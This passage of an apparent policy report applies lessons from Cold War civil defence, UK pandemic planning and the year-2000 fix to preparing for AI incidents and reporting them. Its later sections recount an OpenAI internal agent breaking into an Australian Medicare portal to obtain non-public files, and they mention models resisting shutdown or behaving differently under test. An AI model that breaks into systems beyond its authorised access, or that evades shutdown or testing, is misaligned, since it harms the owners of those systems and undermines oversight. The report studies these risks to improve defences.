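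Senator Henry Jackson, whose subcommittee then had to consider the bill, said he would put it off unless he had a clear sign that President Johnson, who took office after Kennedy's assassination, wanted the programme. Stewart Pittman, the head of civil defence, asked the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to get Johnson to sign a short note. The request reached the White House, but officials there doubted that McNamara meant it. On 2 March 1964 Pittman went to the subcommittee without the note, and Jackson shelved the bill.

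This is Pittman's account, as Blanchard relates it, and Pittman had reason to blame others. But he also admits that he drafted the misleading public explanation, which said that Congress should decide on shelters and missile defence together and mentioned the need to save money. He wanted to spare his staff the news that the president didn't support them. Officials may therefore give a reason for delay, such as the need for further study, when the real one is simply that the leader doesn't support the programme.

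The programme shrank for years afterwards. In early 1970 the government said it had no new proposals because a study was still under way. The study reached the National Security Council that June, but a decision took about two years. It called for more planning that would be useful in both war and natural disasters, within existing budgets. Officials put off marking and stocking shelters until a crisis, although Pittman and other former officials had warned Johnson in 1966 that such preparations might seem too provocative or alarming to begin during one.

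### Evacuation returns under Carter and Reagan

The next plan was crisis relocation, which meant moving people out of likely target areas during the tense days before an attack. Planning began in the mid-1970s. President Carter made it part of national strategy in 1978 but set no date for finishing it. In 1982 President Reagan set a deadline of 1989, and FEMA proposed a seven-year programme costing $4.2 billion.

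The Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA's) civil defence plan assumed that evacuation would take place over three to seven days after the order to leave. FEMA thought a surprise attack very unlikely because the Soviet Union would need at least a week to empty its own cities, and Americans would notice. *The Federal Emergency Management Agency's Plan For Revitalizing U.S. Civil Defense* (1984), a review by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, did not evaluate that assumption. The House Appropriations Committee said it didn't believe relocation would work. Congress granted $147.9 million of the $252.3 million requested for 1983.

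By the end of that budget year, planners had finished 1,489 of the 3,135 basic relocation plans but none of the more detailed ones, which covered police, fire services and food supplies for evacuees. They had also given priority to areas around military bases, though relocation could save the most lives in large cities. FEMA wanted $1.86 billion for this part of its programme, including $1.17 billion for shelter supplies. Congress granted nothing for the supplies in 1983, so even towns with finished plans would have had no federal stocks to feed evacuees.

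FEMA's budget was also based on the hopeful assumption that technical advances would cut the price of a set of radiation instruments from $100 to $30 or $40. FEMA planned to buy 5.5 million sets, which would have cost $550 million at the old price and about $190 million at $35. It was still using a 1966 manual for its emergency operating centres. Of the 3,063 existing centres, 2,713 fell short of its standards.

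Local governments could refuse to take part, and 39 had rejected relocation by June 1982. The size of the places that refused matters more than how many there were. The Texas Observer (1980) wrote that Houston's refusal "casts a long shadow over the program", because an evacuation plan for Texas is badly incomplete without its largest city. GAO's *The Emergency Management Assistance Program Should Contribute More Directly* (1982) advised FEMA to have each state identify the non-participating places in critical areas. Inaction was more common than refusal, as most local governments gave planners the information they needed but did little to turn the plans into working procedures.

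FEMA accepted most of the auditors' advice, but GAO later noted that FEMA's actions would probably change because the National Security Council was reconsidering the purpose of civil defence. GAO found that by 1986 FEMA was using civil defence money mainly to plan for natural and technological disasters, although the law allowed this only where it also helped prepare for an attack. The money probably did more good there, but FEMA's spending also shows how a shared programme can neglect its rarest emergency. That is the reason for reserving some posts in a general crisis team for AI specialists.

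### Britain's secret plans

Britain faced the same change in assumptions and responded quickly at first. In the winter of 1954–55 William Strath, who was in charge of central war planning, led a study for the Cabinet's Home Defence Committee on what hydrogen bombs would do to the country. He reported in March (British Online Archives, *A threat of the utmost gravity to our survival as a nation*). On 25 March the committee's chairman, Norman Brook, recorded that the committee and the civil servants who headed the departments concerned endorsed the report "in substance" (Brook (1955), in *Fall-out from a hydrogen bomb*).

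Despite the agreement of senior officials, Britain's reserves of food and supplies always stayed below the planned levels, according to Smith's *Què fer si arriba el cas*, a history of British planning after the hydrogen bomb. Meanwhile, government pamphlets advised people to wash radioactive dust off with soap and water. Three years after the Strath report, the home secretary, R. A. Butler, was still telling Parliament about "comprehensive and continuing studies" of a nuclear attack, according to Hansard (1958), the official record of its debates.

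The Government War Book lasted better. It set out what the government would do as it moved from peace to war, and each department had to keep its own version. According to the National Archives, these books were revised almost continuously, and officials acted out the Cabinet's discussions in a crisis during an exercise called Felstead. The work required little money beyond officials' salaries, and every department had a named task. The War Book could be a reasonable starting point for an AI plan.

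But the War Book relied on ministers presenting an emergency powers bill to Parliament at the start of a crisis, which would work only if Parliament had time to pass it. The National Archives' *Revision of Volume 4 of the Government War Book* lists a file from 1979 to 1990 that the Cabinet Office still withholds, so outsiders cannot judge how good the later plans were.

Preparations that cost more were easier to cut. In January 1968, two months after devaluing the pound, the Labour government reduced civil defence to "care and maintenance" to save money. It disbanded the Civil Defence Corps, whose volunteers were supposed to rescue and care for survivors. The threat of nuclear war remained, and in 1967 the Joint Intelligence Committee had named 20 major cities among the country's probable targets. Departments could still revise the War Book after 1968, but they no longer had the Corps's volunteers.

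### The exercise that councils stopped

Margaret Thatcher's government tried to revive civil defence and planned a national exercise, Hard Rock, for the autumn of 1982. The exercise needed local councils because they would have had to feed, house and inform survivors after a real attack. By October 1981 four English county councils had declined to join, according to Hansard (1981). More followed, but sources disagree about how many. Subterranea Britannica's *Civil Defence in the 1980s* says that about half the councils refused, many of which opposed nuclear weapons and had declared themselves nuclear-free zones. Hansard's *Nuclear civil defence* records a member of parliament claiming that all the Welsh counties had refused, and Thatcher replying that three of the eight had taken part in the planning. Councils did not have to tell the government if they were staying out, which may partly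 explain why the counts differ.

On 14 July 1982 the home secretary, William Whitelaw, postponed the exercise. He said he was not satisfied with local planning and was considering changing the regulations that governed it (Hansard (1982)). The government never held the exercise. The historian Anthony Eames attributes the cancellation to growing opposition from antinuclear activists (Eames (2019), in *"Hard Luck" for "Hard Rock"*). Both explanations can be true, since councils that boycotted the exercise wouldn't have completed their plans for it. Although Parliament had passed a Civil Defence Act in 1948, ministers had no quick way to make unwilling councils take part.

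Campbell (1982), in *Bad Day at Hard Rock*, reported that the exercise also imagined a nuclear war in which almost no major British city or American base was hit. Computer analysis at two universities suggested that even this limited attack would kill or severely injure 12 million people. Statewatch's *Operation Hard Rock* (1982), a summary of the Guardian's coverage, repeats Campbell's claim that the government had changed the targets to make them politically acceptable. Campbell was a critic of the programme, and his claim about the motive is hard to check. But an exercise that spared almost all major cities would not have tested whether anyone could help them after an attack.

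### Could any plan have worked?

Many critics held that no civil defence plan could have worked against thousands of hydrogen bombs, even with better assumptions, firmer approval and more money. They also argued that planning made nuclear war look survivable and so perhaps more likely. Dissent's *The Lie of "Crisis Relocation"* presented Reagan's evacuation programme as a means of carrying out a provocative nuclear strategy. Eames reports that campaigners in Britain argued that civil defence wasn't meant to protect citizens at all.

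Some evidence for the first claim comes from Bardyl Tirana, who had run American civil defence. In 1979 he estimated that a large nuclear war would kill about 140 million Americans and leave 80 million alive by accident. He thought thirty years of civil defence might have added six to eight million survivors. FEMA later said that relocation could raise the share of the population that initially survived from about 40% to 80%, but this required days of warning. To stay alive, the evacuees would also have needed food, water and shelter, which Congress hadn't funded.

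On the other side, Blanchard says that every government study from 1945 to 1974 found that civil defence could save tens of millions of lives. The two sides were partly talking about different people. Civil defence could do little for someone caught without warning in the centre of a target city, but a family 100 miles away could survive the fallout in a good basement. We can't know how many people would have lived, because there was no nuclear war and the US never paid for a full shelter system. But doubts about whether shelters worked helped to keep them unfunded. Albert Thomas, who chaired the House subcommittee that controlled civil defence funding for much of this period, did not believe in shelters and thought the country's corner drugstores were an adequate medical stockpile.

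The claim that planning encourages war is harder to assess. If civil defence was useless, it could have made leaders bolder only if they wrongly believed in it. Kennedy apparently did not, since he told Congress that it could neither deter an attack nor guarantee protection from blast. Carter's policy gives the critics a better case because it made civil defence part of nuclear strategy, with the aim of strengthening deterrence and making the US harder to threaten in a crisis. None of this shows that any president took a greater risk because of an evacuation plan, but people opposed preparations that might have saved lives simply because they feared one would.

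### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The claim that no plan for nuclear war could have worked is much weaker when applied to most AI incidents. A hospital that loses its software for three days still has its building, doctors and drugs, and neighbouring regions can help. Only strict loss of control, which is permanent, resembles a nuclear war that leaves nobody able to respond.

No nuclear attack ever tested the shelter and evacuation plans, so officials could rely on a poor assumption for years without finding out it was wrong. AI planners have some real events to learn from. The attack on Hugging Face has already shown that a warning can go unheeded for weeks and that commercial models may refuse to help investigators.

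AI is harder to prepare for in other ways. Governments built and tested nuclear weapons themselves, so they could measure blast and fallout, even if they told their own planners too late. The most advanced AI models are made by companies, which know most about them. AI is also changing faster than nuclear weapons did. American civil defence had to revise its main assumptions several times in about a decade, whereas a plan for AI agents could be out of date within a year. Crisis relocation allowed at least three days for people to leave, but officials in the payments and hospital example have one hour to decide.

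AI preparedness could create a version of the survivability problem if having a plan for losing an AI service made hospitals more willing to depend on the service. This would be reasonable if the plan worked, since many useful services carry some risk of failure, but dangerous if the hospitals had a written plan that they could not carry out.

An AI company's refusal to cooperate could remove the government's best means of stopping an incident, because the company may be the only body able to halt the model causing the harm. The councils that boycotted Hard Rock, by contrast, could spoil an exercise but had no power over whether a war started or ended.

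## What pandemic planning and the year 2000 computer problem show

No nuclear attack ever tested civil defence, but two other large programmes did face the events they were preparing for. British ministers and officials had approved assumptions for a pandemic years before Covid-19, and some of the most important were wrong. Two decades before that pandemic, governments repaired a fault in their computers ahead of a fixed deadline. Lessons are easy to draw in hindsight, so each lesson should be tested by asking whether following it would have changed a decision that somebody made at the time.

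### The influenza scenario

Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in its first report, *Module 1 report* (2024), that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Influenza had ranked as the country's most significant civil emergency risk since 2005. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, officials told him that an influenza pandemic had a 3% chance of occurring each year, because there had been three in the twentieth century, and would kill 750,000 people in the reasonable worst case.

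These assumptions were far more specific than anything ministers have approved for AI. The risk assessments also had a second scenario, for a new infectious disease other than influenza:

| Assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: casualties | Other new disease: deaths | Other new disease: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
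| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

The figures for the other disease came from the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, which is caused by a coronavirus. An expert committee had warned that it could not estimate how likely or how harmful a new infection would be, but the health department used SARS as its only model. So planners had one scenario in which influenza harmed 30 million people and another in which the other disease harmed at most 10,000. Only influenza could reach pandemic scale in these scenarios, and neither covered the range between them, where Covid-19 fell.

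The government's pandemic strategy, published in 2011, assumed that half the population would fall ill, and that 2.5% of those who did would die and 1% to 4% would need hospital care. In a population of 67 million, that means up to 837,500 deaths and between 335,000 and 1.34 million hospital patients. Local services were to cope with up to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks.

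These numbers were not too optimistic. The worse mistake was to assume that a new virus would almost certainly spread whatever the government did, and that local measures could not be relied on even to buy time. On that assumption, there was no reason to build a system for testing and tracing millions of people, or to consider quarantine on that scale. Yet for the smaller outbreak, planners assumed that basic contact tracing would work. They never asked what would happen if a disease like SARS infected two million people instead of two thousand.

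Hancock told the inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" did more damage than the decision to plan for influenza. He had been responsible for the strategy for 18 months when the pandemic began, and Hallett partly blames him for not having it examined.

A different assumption about prevention would probably have changed at least one decision. In January 2017 a group of government disease modellers discussed the shortage of laboratory capacity in a pandemic. Public Health England, the agency responsible for testing, was confident that everything possible had been done. That was a reasonable answer if tests were only for tracking the disease, but not if they were supposed to stop it. If officials had planned to use tests to stop the disease, they would have had to work out the cost of more laboratories, or of contracts with private ones. Ministers might have refused to pay, but the option existed.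 After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, South Korea built up a network of public and private laboratories that let it expand testing quickly in 2020.

### What the exercises found

British officials had also looked at the South Korean outbreak. In February 2016 they held Exercise Alice, in which an imaginary MERS outbreak grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases, with 650 possible contacts. The participants discussed South Korea's quarantine of about 17,000 people and agreed on 12 actions. One was to write a briefing paper on the South Korean outbreak, and another was to compare the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation. The health department did not assign the actions to anyone, and it never completed the paper or the planning for quarantine. Assigning the paper to one official with a deadline might have been enough to get it written, though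 not to make ministers act on it.

Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much larger. Over three days, more than 950 people from the health department, 12 other departments, the health services, the devolved nations, six prisons and eight local emergency partnerships rehearsed an influenza pandemic. They held four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. The scenario began in the seventh week, with up to half the population affected and between 200,000 and 400,000 extra deaths.

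The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons. Hospitals, social care and mortuaries could not expand enough, departments were planning separately, and people relied on their memories of the mild 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of the written plans. The main conclusion was that Britain's preparations were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

Cygnus was good at revealing shortages, but it could not reveal the mistake about prevention because it was set in the seventh week of the pandemic, too late to practise stopping the virus. Nobody found out that the country had no means of trying. Only eight of the 42 local partnerships took part. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the report in 2020, after another body had gone to court for it.

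Later events show more clearly why planning stalls. In February 2017 a ministerial committee discussed pandemic influenza, with the prime minister, Theresa May, present. It agreed to look at keeping non-essential workers at home, at scenarios for different kinds of pandemic, and at more radical ways to control transmission. The committee did not discuss the main conclusion of Cygnus. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, run jointly by the health department and the Cabinet Office, then drew up a work plan that left out all three ideas. The plan covered social care, staff absence, excess deaths and draft emergency legislation. These were useful subjects, but they mostly concerned the consequences of letting the disease spread.

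Even this work fell behind. In August 2017 Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat, warned that the health department had not committed enough resources. The board had promised to finish everything by early 2018, but that April ministers set out another year of work. The committee that had ordered the work never met again. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and its next meeting after that was on 23 January 2020, when the new coronavirus was already spreading. Hancock said hearing about the board had reassured him, because there was "a resourced structure to make it happen".

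### How fair is the inquiry's criticism?

Hallett also found that the planning bodies were bewilderingly complex, that advisers were prone to groupthink and that ministers didn't question them enough. The government virtually abandoned the 2011 strategy as soon as Covid-19 arrived. It had no guidelines for a lockdown, so it devised the lockdown during the emergency. The Treasury had no plan for the economic effects of a pandemic. The response is expected to cost the government more than £376 billion.

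Officials partly defended the planning. Hammond said her secretariat lacked the capacity to plan for many different pandemics. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed that planners had neglected prevention, but thought it sensible to have a plan for when prevention fails. Hallett rejected some witnesses' claim that nobody could have foreseen Covid-19, because SARS and MERS had already shown what coronaviruses could do.

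People raised some of the same objections at the time, so her criticism is not just hindsight. In October 2013 Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister that departments used the risk assessment fairly well to handle emergencies but only patchily to prevent them. He made similar points to officials twice in 2014, and told the inquiry that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record". Nobody in government was required to answer his criticism.

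Reviewing the government's strategy more often, another popular lesson, would not necessarily have fixed its flaws. Officials recorded in November 2018 and November 2019 that the strategy needed a "refresh", but they meant minor edits. Hallett thought that a review of this kind was unlikely to have addressed the underlying flaws. An expiry date on the strategy would have helped only if it had forced someone to justify its assumptions from scratch.

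### What the government has changed

In July 2025 the UK Government (2025) reported its progress on Hallett's ten recommendations. The position at that point was:

| Recommendation | Government's position in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| A single ministerial committee for resilience | Closed, after creating one in July 2024 |
| Regular public reports on preparedness | Closed, with an annual statement to Parliament |
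| One strategy for the whole UK | Declined as "unwieldy"; an action plan and separate plans for each catastrophic risk instead |
| A new independent body set up by law | Declined; panels of outside experts instead |
| A UK-wide pandemic exercise | Exercise Pegasus planned for September to November 2025 |
| Published lessons from exercises | Accepted for the largest exercises, though reports may take up to 12 months |

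The government also kept lead departments, but the Cabinet Office now shares leadership on risks that affect the whole of society, such as a pandemic or a national power cut. Each catastrophic risk has an internal plan that sets out when the Cabinet Office takes over the response. If ministers put serious AI incidents in this category, the Cabinet Office would share leadership on them, and there would be a written threshold for when it takes over.

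A recommendation can be closed without being carried out in full. Hallett wanted the leader or deputy leader of the government to chair the committee, but the government gave the job to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a Cabinet Office minister. For outside advice, a Cabinet Office document described eight standing panels that challenge the risk assessment, but the progress update, dated the same day, said that five were running and the other three would be ready by early 2026.

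The expert panels that replace the proposed independent body may matter more. Each has a chair from outside government, and its members can interview officials. The government has promised to publish the panels' recommendations and what it did about them, unless the material is too sensitive. It had no such obligation with Walport's letters. But the Cabinet Office arranges the panels and could end them without asking Parliament, which would be harder with a body set up by law.

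### How the United States met the year 2000 deadline

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. This error might cause a program to miscalculate a payment, reject a valid record or stop working.

GAO's 1997 guide *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* warned that every federal agency was at risk of widespread failures. Agencies had to list their important systems, convert them to four-digit years and test them before 1 January 2000. In May 1997, only 21% of the most important systems at the 24 largest agencies were ready. By December 1999, the figure was 99.9%, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000).

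The fixed deadline gave everyone the same date to work towards, but agencies did very little until the people in charge came under more pressure. From May 1997 the White House budget office required agencies to report every quarter. A congressional subcommittee gave them public grades, and congressional committees held more than 100 hearings in four years. The energy department said that the grades got the attention of its senior managers.

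In February 1998 President Clinton created a council on the year 2000 computer problem. Its chair oversaw the agencies, dealt with states and companies, and spoke for the government abroad. Clinton told agency heads to give the work the highest priority. Anne Reed, the agriculture department's chief information officer, said in Nextgov's *Lessons learned* (2000) that the breakthrough came when managers realised their programmes would stop if they neglected the problem.

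GAO's criticism pushed the Federal Aviation Administration to prepare better for the year 2000 problem. In January 1998 the agency had no central team for the problem, no complete list of its important systems and no schedule. After the criticism it set up a strong programme office, and by September 1999 GAO judged its progress excellent.

In October 1998 Congress made $3.35 billion in emergency money available, on top of what agencies were already spending from their budgets. The budget office reviewed each request, and Congress then had 15 days to consider it. The money let agencies pay to fix problems they discovered late. The Treasury Department said some of its critical systems would not have been ready without this money and the freedom to move other funds around. Agencies could also rehire retired staff without the usual cut in their pay or pension, and offer bonuses to programmers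 who might otherwise leave.

Companies had been afraid to share what they knew, because they might be sued over a mistaken statement about a product or break competition law by cooperating with rivals. Another law passed that October gave them limited protection. Afterwards, large telephone companies offered to share information with smaller ones, and electricity companies met to compare problems and repairs.

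Agencies also had to prepare in case their repairs failed. They wrote and tested plans for keeping each essential service going. At a nuclear site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, a file transfer failed after the date change because one program wrote four-digit years and another expected two. Staff used magnetic tapes instead until they fixed the problem.

GAO concluded that leadership, congressional oversight, cooperation with companies, money and testing all mattered, but its conclusion is less useful for deciding which mattered most. GAO had advised on the programme, and it did not check the agencies' accounts of their own success. The evidence is clearest for the money and the legal protection, because people could name specific things they did afterwards that they couldn't or wouldn't do before.

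### Was the threat exaggerated?

Because little went wrong, sceptics have argued that much of the work on the year 2000 problem was unnecessary. Their best evidence is that countries that spent little on it also avoided disaster.

The fault was real. By mid-February 2000, the companies that processed claims for Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099. Most came from doctors and hospitals that had not upgraded their computers. An American military intelligence system stopped processing satellite data and was not fully working again until 3 January. At eight sites, equipment that warns pilots of dangerous winds failed for about two hours.

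However, these cases also support the sceptics' case. Claims with bad dates had to be sent again, and engineers repaired the wind equipment the same day, so perhaps governments could have left more systems alone and fixed them when they broke. But these were the few faults left after years of repairs, when engineers were standing by and had little else to do. If thousands of important systems had failed that morning, the wind equipment might have taken much longer to repair.

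The countries that spent little are also an imperfect comparison. A Senate committee found that countries and companies that started late benefited greatly from what others had learned, much of it published on the internet. They could copy a repair that an American company had paid to develop. Some also depended less on computers, so the same fault did less harm.

The smooth result therefore doesn't prove that all the money was well spent. The experience of low-spending countries doesn't prove that it was wasted either, but it is a good reason to doubt that every minor system needed the same treatment as air traffic control. An official in 1998 could have acted on that doubt by repairing essential systems first and letting trivial ones fail, and many agencies did rank their systems by risk.

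### Which features AI planning shares

AI incidents resemble a pandemic in some respects and the date problem in others:

| Feature | Pandemic | Year 2000 problem | AI incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | None | Fixed | None |
| Ownership | The health department, with help from the centre | Each agency head, overseen by a council chair with the president's backing | Several bodies, with no clear leader in Britain |
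| Testability | Exercises with imaginary patients | Real programs, with the date set forward | Good for losing a service, poor for the behaviour of future models |
| Challenge to assumptions | Advisers whom officials could ignore | Little needed about the date itself | Experts disagree, and few official figures exist to challenge |

The White House budget office told GAO that the date problem was much simpler than computer security, because it had a fixed deadline and the threat didn't keep changing. The contrast with AI is even greater. A government can set its own deadline for an AI plan, but the work after Cygnus shows how easily such dates slip. Public progress reports would be easier to copy than a fixed deadline. If the influenza board had had to publish one every quarter, the reports would have shown no progress for a year, and Hancock would have had little reason to feel reassured.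 A similar report on AI could give the share of hospitals that have practised working without their AI services, without naming the ones that failed.

Putting one department clearly in charge isn't enough to keep preparations going. Pandemic influenza had an obvious lead department, a strategy and a board, and the work still stopped. Naming a lead department for AI would remove one cause of delay, but that department would also have other emergencies to deal with. The chair of the American year 2000 council worked only on that problem and could appeal to the president, which made it harder for agencies to put the work off.

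Governments can test part of an AI plan much as they tested computer systems for the year 2000 problem. A hospital, for example, can switch off its AI service for a day and see what happens. It first has to know where it uses AI, and finding out may take longer than expected, since no federal agency had a complete list of its computer systems until it had to make one for the year 2000 problem. An exercise is less useful for learning whether a future model would resist a shutdown, because participants can only act out what the exercise's designers already believe.

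The most important warning for AI planners is the mistake British pandemic planners made about prevention. They prepared mainly to deal with the sick and the dead rather than to stop the disease. AI planners who likewise assume that nothing can be stopped may do no more than buy paper forms and train clerks. Those who make the reverse mistake, and assume that a company can always halt its model within two hours, may never prepare for an open-weight model that nobody can recall. A plan should include a case in which the halt works and one in which it fails. It also needs a medium-sized scenario, which the published AI scenarios lack, as the disease scenarios did.

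Adding more outside reviewers would help only if they bring different experience. Experts across the Western world agreed that influenza was the greatest pandemic threat, so a panel of them might well have approved the British plan. People who had managed SARS in Taiwan or MERS in South Korea could have shown that testing and quarantine might work. For AI, a panel of model developers and academics might share assumptions that a hospital's night manager, or an engineer who has removed an AI agent from a live network, would question.

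## Detecting an incident and getting the warning to people who can act

Doctors and laboratories routinely report unusual illnesses to public health agencies, but there is no comparable routine for AI incidents. The first sign of one may appear inside a private company or on a victim's server, and a government can't start its emergency plan until the news reaches someone with the authority to activate it.

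### Who sees the first sign

The developer usually has the most information about an incident, because it holds the records of what its agents did. Somani and colleagues found that relying on developers is a weak basis for early warning. Governments depend on tests that developers run before releasing a model and on the developers' own monitoring afterwards, with few independent checks, and a model may behave differently in testing than in use. Experts also disagree about which abilities or behaviour should count as a warning sign of loss of control.

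A cloud provider, which rents out the computers that many models run on, might notice a jump in computing use or unusual outgoing traffic. But it doesn't normally read its customers' work, so it may not know the cause. Somani and colleagues want governments and companies to share more information, including about who is using large amounts of computing. This would help most with open-weight models, which their developers can't monitor.

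The victim may be the first to notice an incident, as Hugging Face was in July, or may not notice it at all. An intelligence agency is well placed to learn of a foreign plan to steal a model, but not to spot a mistake inside a domestic company.

In 2024 Wasil and colleagues proposed that officials regularly interview employees of leading AI companies and station auditors inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. They also proposed a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, and a dedicated unit to alert national security advisers. Australia had none of these arrangements for AI incidents in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into a government website.

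### The Medicare case

OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister released to parliament, to reconstruct what followed. The documents put the break-in at around 4am or 5am on 19 June, Australian time. The prime minister gave the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States.

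| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 84 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 85 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and report it to the national cyber security centre | 89 |
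| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute learn of it | 93 |

Nobody seems to have known about the breach for the first 55 days. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found it in a review of billions of past agent runs, which began only after the attack on Hugging Face. Government systems also missed the breach, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). In 2024 auditors had already judged the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*.

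OpenAI then took 29 days to tell the agency. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, but Services Australia held the server's records and could have helped. OpenAI also had an obvious chance to mention the incident when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles. That meeting took place about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

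The government accounts for the last nine days of the delay. OpenAI's email about a "security vulnerability" arrived at 2.42am on a Thursday in an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found it at 2.12pm on the Friday and began to validate the claim on the Monday. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* says that she heard that week, but Albanese's office did not hear until the weekend. Australia's AI safety institute was among the last to be informed.

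OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Marles called the impact "relatively minor". But the flaw stayed open for at least 84 days, and anyone else could have found it in that time. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, has said that attackers once took about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected vulnerability and now take about 10 hours.

### Who must report, and how quickly

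No Australian law obliged OpenAI to tell anybody about the incident. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech report on the government's response, notes that disclosure was entirely up to the companies. Some reporting duties exist elsewhere. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority about one event, unlike the voluntary exchange of safety knowledge, which NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes as continuous and running in several directions.

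Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act does the same for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and a voluntary code of practice adds deadlines. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill instead covers the organisations that incidents disrupt, such as energy companies, hospitals, data centres and IT contractors, whether or not AI is involved.

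| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", such as death or injury from loss of control, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | In force since January 2026 |
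| RAISE Act | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours after the company determines that one occurred | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident", such as a death or serious harm to health, property or critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Duty in force since August 2025 |
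| EU code of practice | The same incidents, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Voluntary; published in July 2025 |
| UK cyber bill | An incident with a significant actual or likely effect on an essential or digital service | 24 hours for a first notice, 72 for a full one | The sector's regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre | Introduced in November 2025; its duties depend on further regulations |

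Most of these triggers require serious harm or something close to it, so they exclude most near misses. Every deadline also runs from when a company discovers or confirms the incident rather than when it happens, so a company that monitors its agents poorly can miss an incident and still comply.

The Future Society, a policy organisation that works on AI emergencies, also objects to relying on the laws of California, New York and the EU because "reporting is not response". No US federal plan sets out what happens once a system crosses a dangerous threshold. A Californian emergency office could receive a perfect report on the first day while nobody in Washington had a prepared task.

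### Judging an incident against an earlier promise

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a broader duty. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable danger. The argument would rest on specific claims, each supported by evidence. For example, a developer might claim that the model cannot help a technically skilled person who isn't a cybersecurity expert find and exploit a software flaw. Any event that weakens one of these claims would count as an incident.

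Suppose a student with no security training uses the model to find a serious flaw in a hospital's software and reports it to the hospital. Nobody is harmed, so most of the laws in the table would require nothing. Under Ortega's proposal, the developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at most. The agency could coordinate emergency containment, investigate the cause with access to the model, and then require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. Ortega borrows these ideas from American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, where regulators also want to hear about events that could have led to harm.

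The proposal settles much of the argument about definitions before an emergency. Its weakness is that developers write the claims themselves. A vague claim is hard to weaken, so the least careful developers might have the fewest incidents to report unless the agency could reject a poor case. The proposal also covers only models already available to the public, so it would have missed the Medicare breach and the attack on Hugging Face, which involved internal testing. Ortega says developers could in principle write cases for internal use too.

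### What the duties would have changed in Australia

Suppose each rule had covered the Medicare breach, with Services Australia as the recipient and the deadline counted from 12 August, by which time OpenAI had certainly recorded the breach.

| Rule | Latest date for notice | Days saved | Obstacle in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortega's proposal (24 hours) | 13 August | 28 | Not law, and limited to released models |
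| RAISE Act (72 hours) | 15 August | 26 | Not yet in force; nobody was hurt |
| EU code (5 days for a cyber breach) | 17 August | 24 | Voluntary; the notice would go to European authorities |
| SB 53 (15 days) | 27 August | 14 | Nobody was hurt; the notice would go to California |

Even the strictest rule would have cut only 28 of the 93 days that news of the break-in took to reach the prime minister's office, all of them between OpenAI's discovery and its email. A duty like the one in the British bill would have applied at a later step, requiring Services Australia to pass on the news within a day of finding the email. The national cyber security centre would then have heard on 12 September instead of 15 September, if Services Australia had treated an unconfirmed email about a minor breach as reportable.

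The longest delay, the 55 days before discovery, happened because monitoring failed at both ends, and no reporting deadline could have shortened it. Shortening the nine-day delay inside the government would have required a hotline of the kind Wasil and colleagues describe, and a rule that staff forward any message from an AI company about its own agents without waiting to finish checking it.

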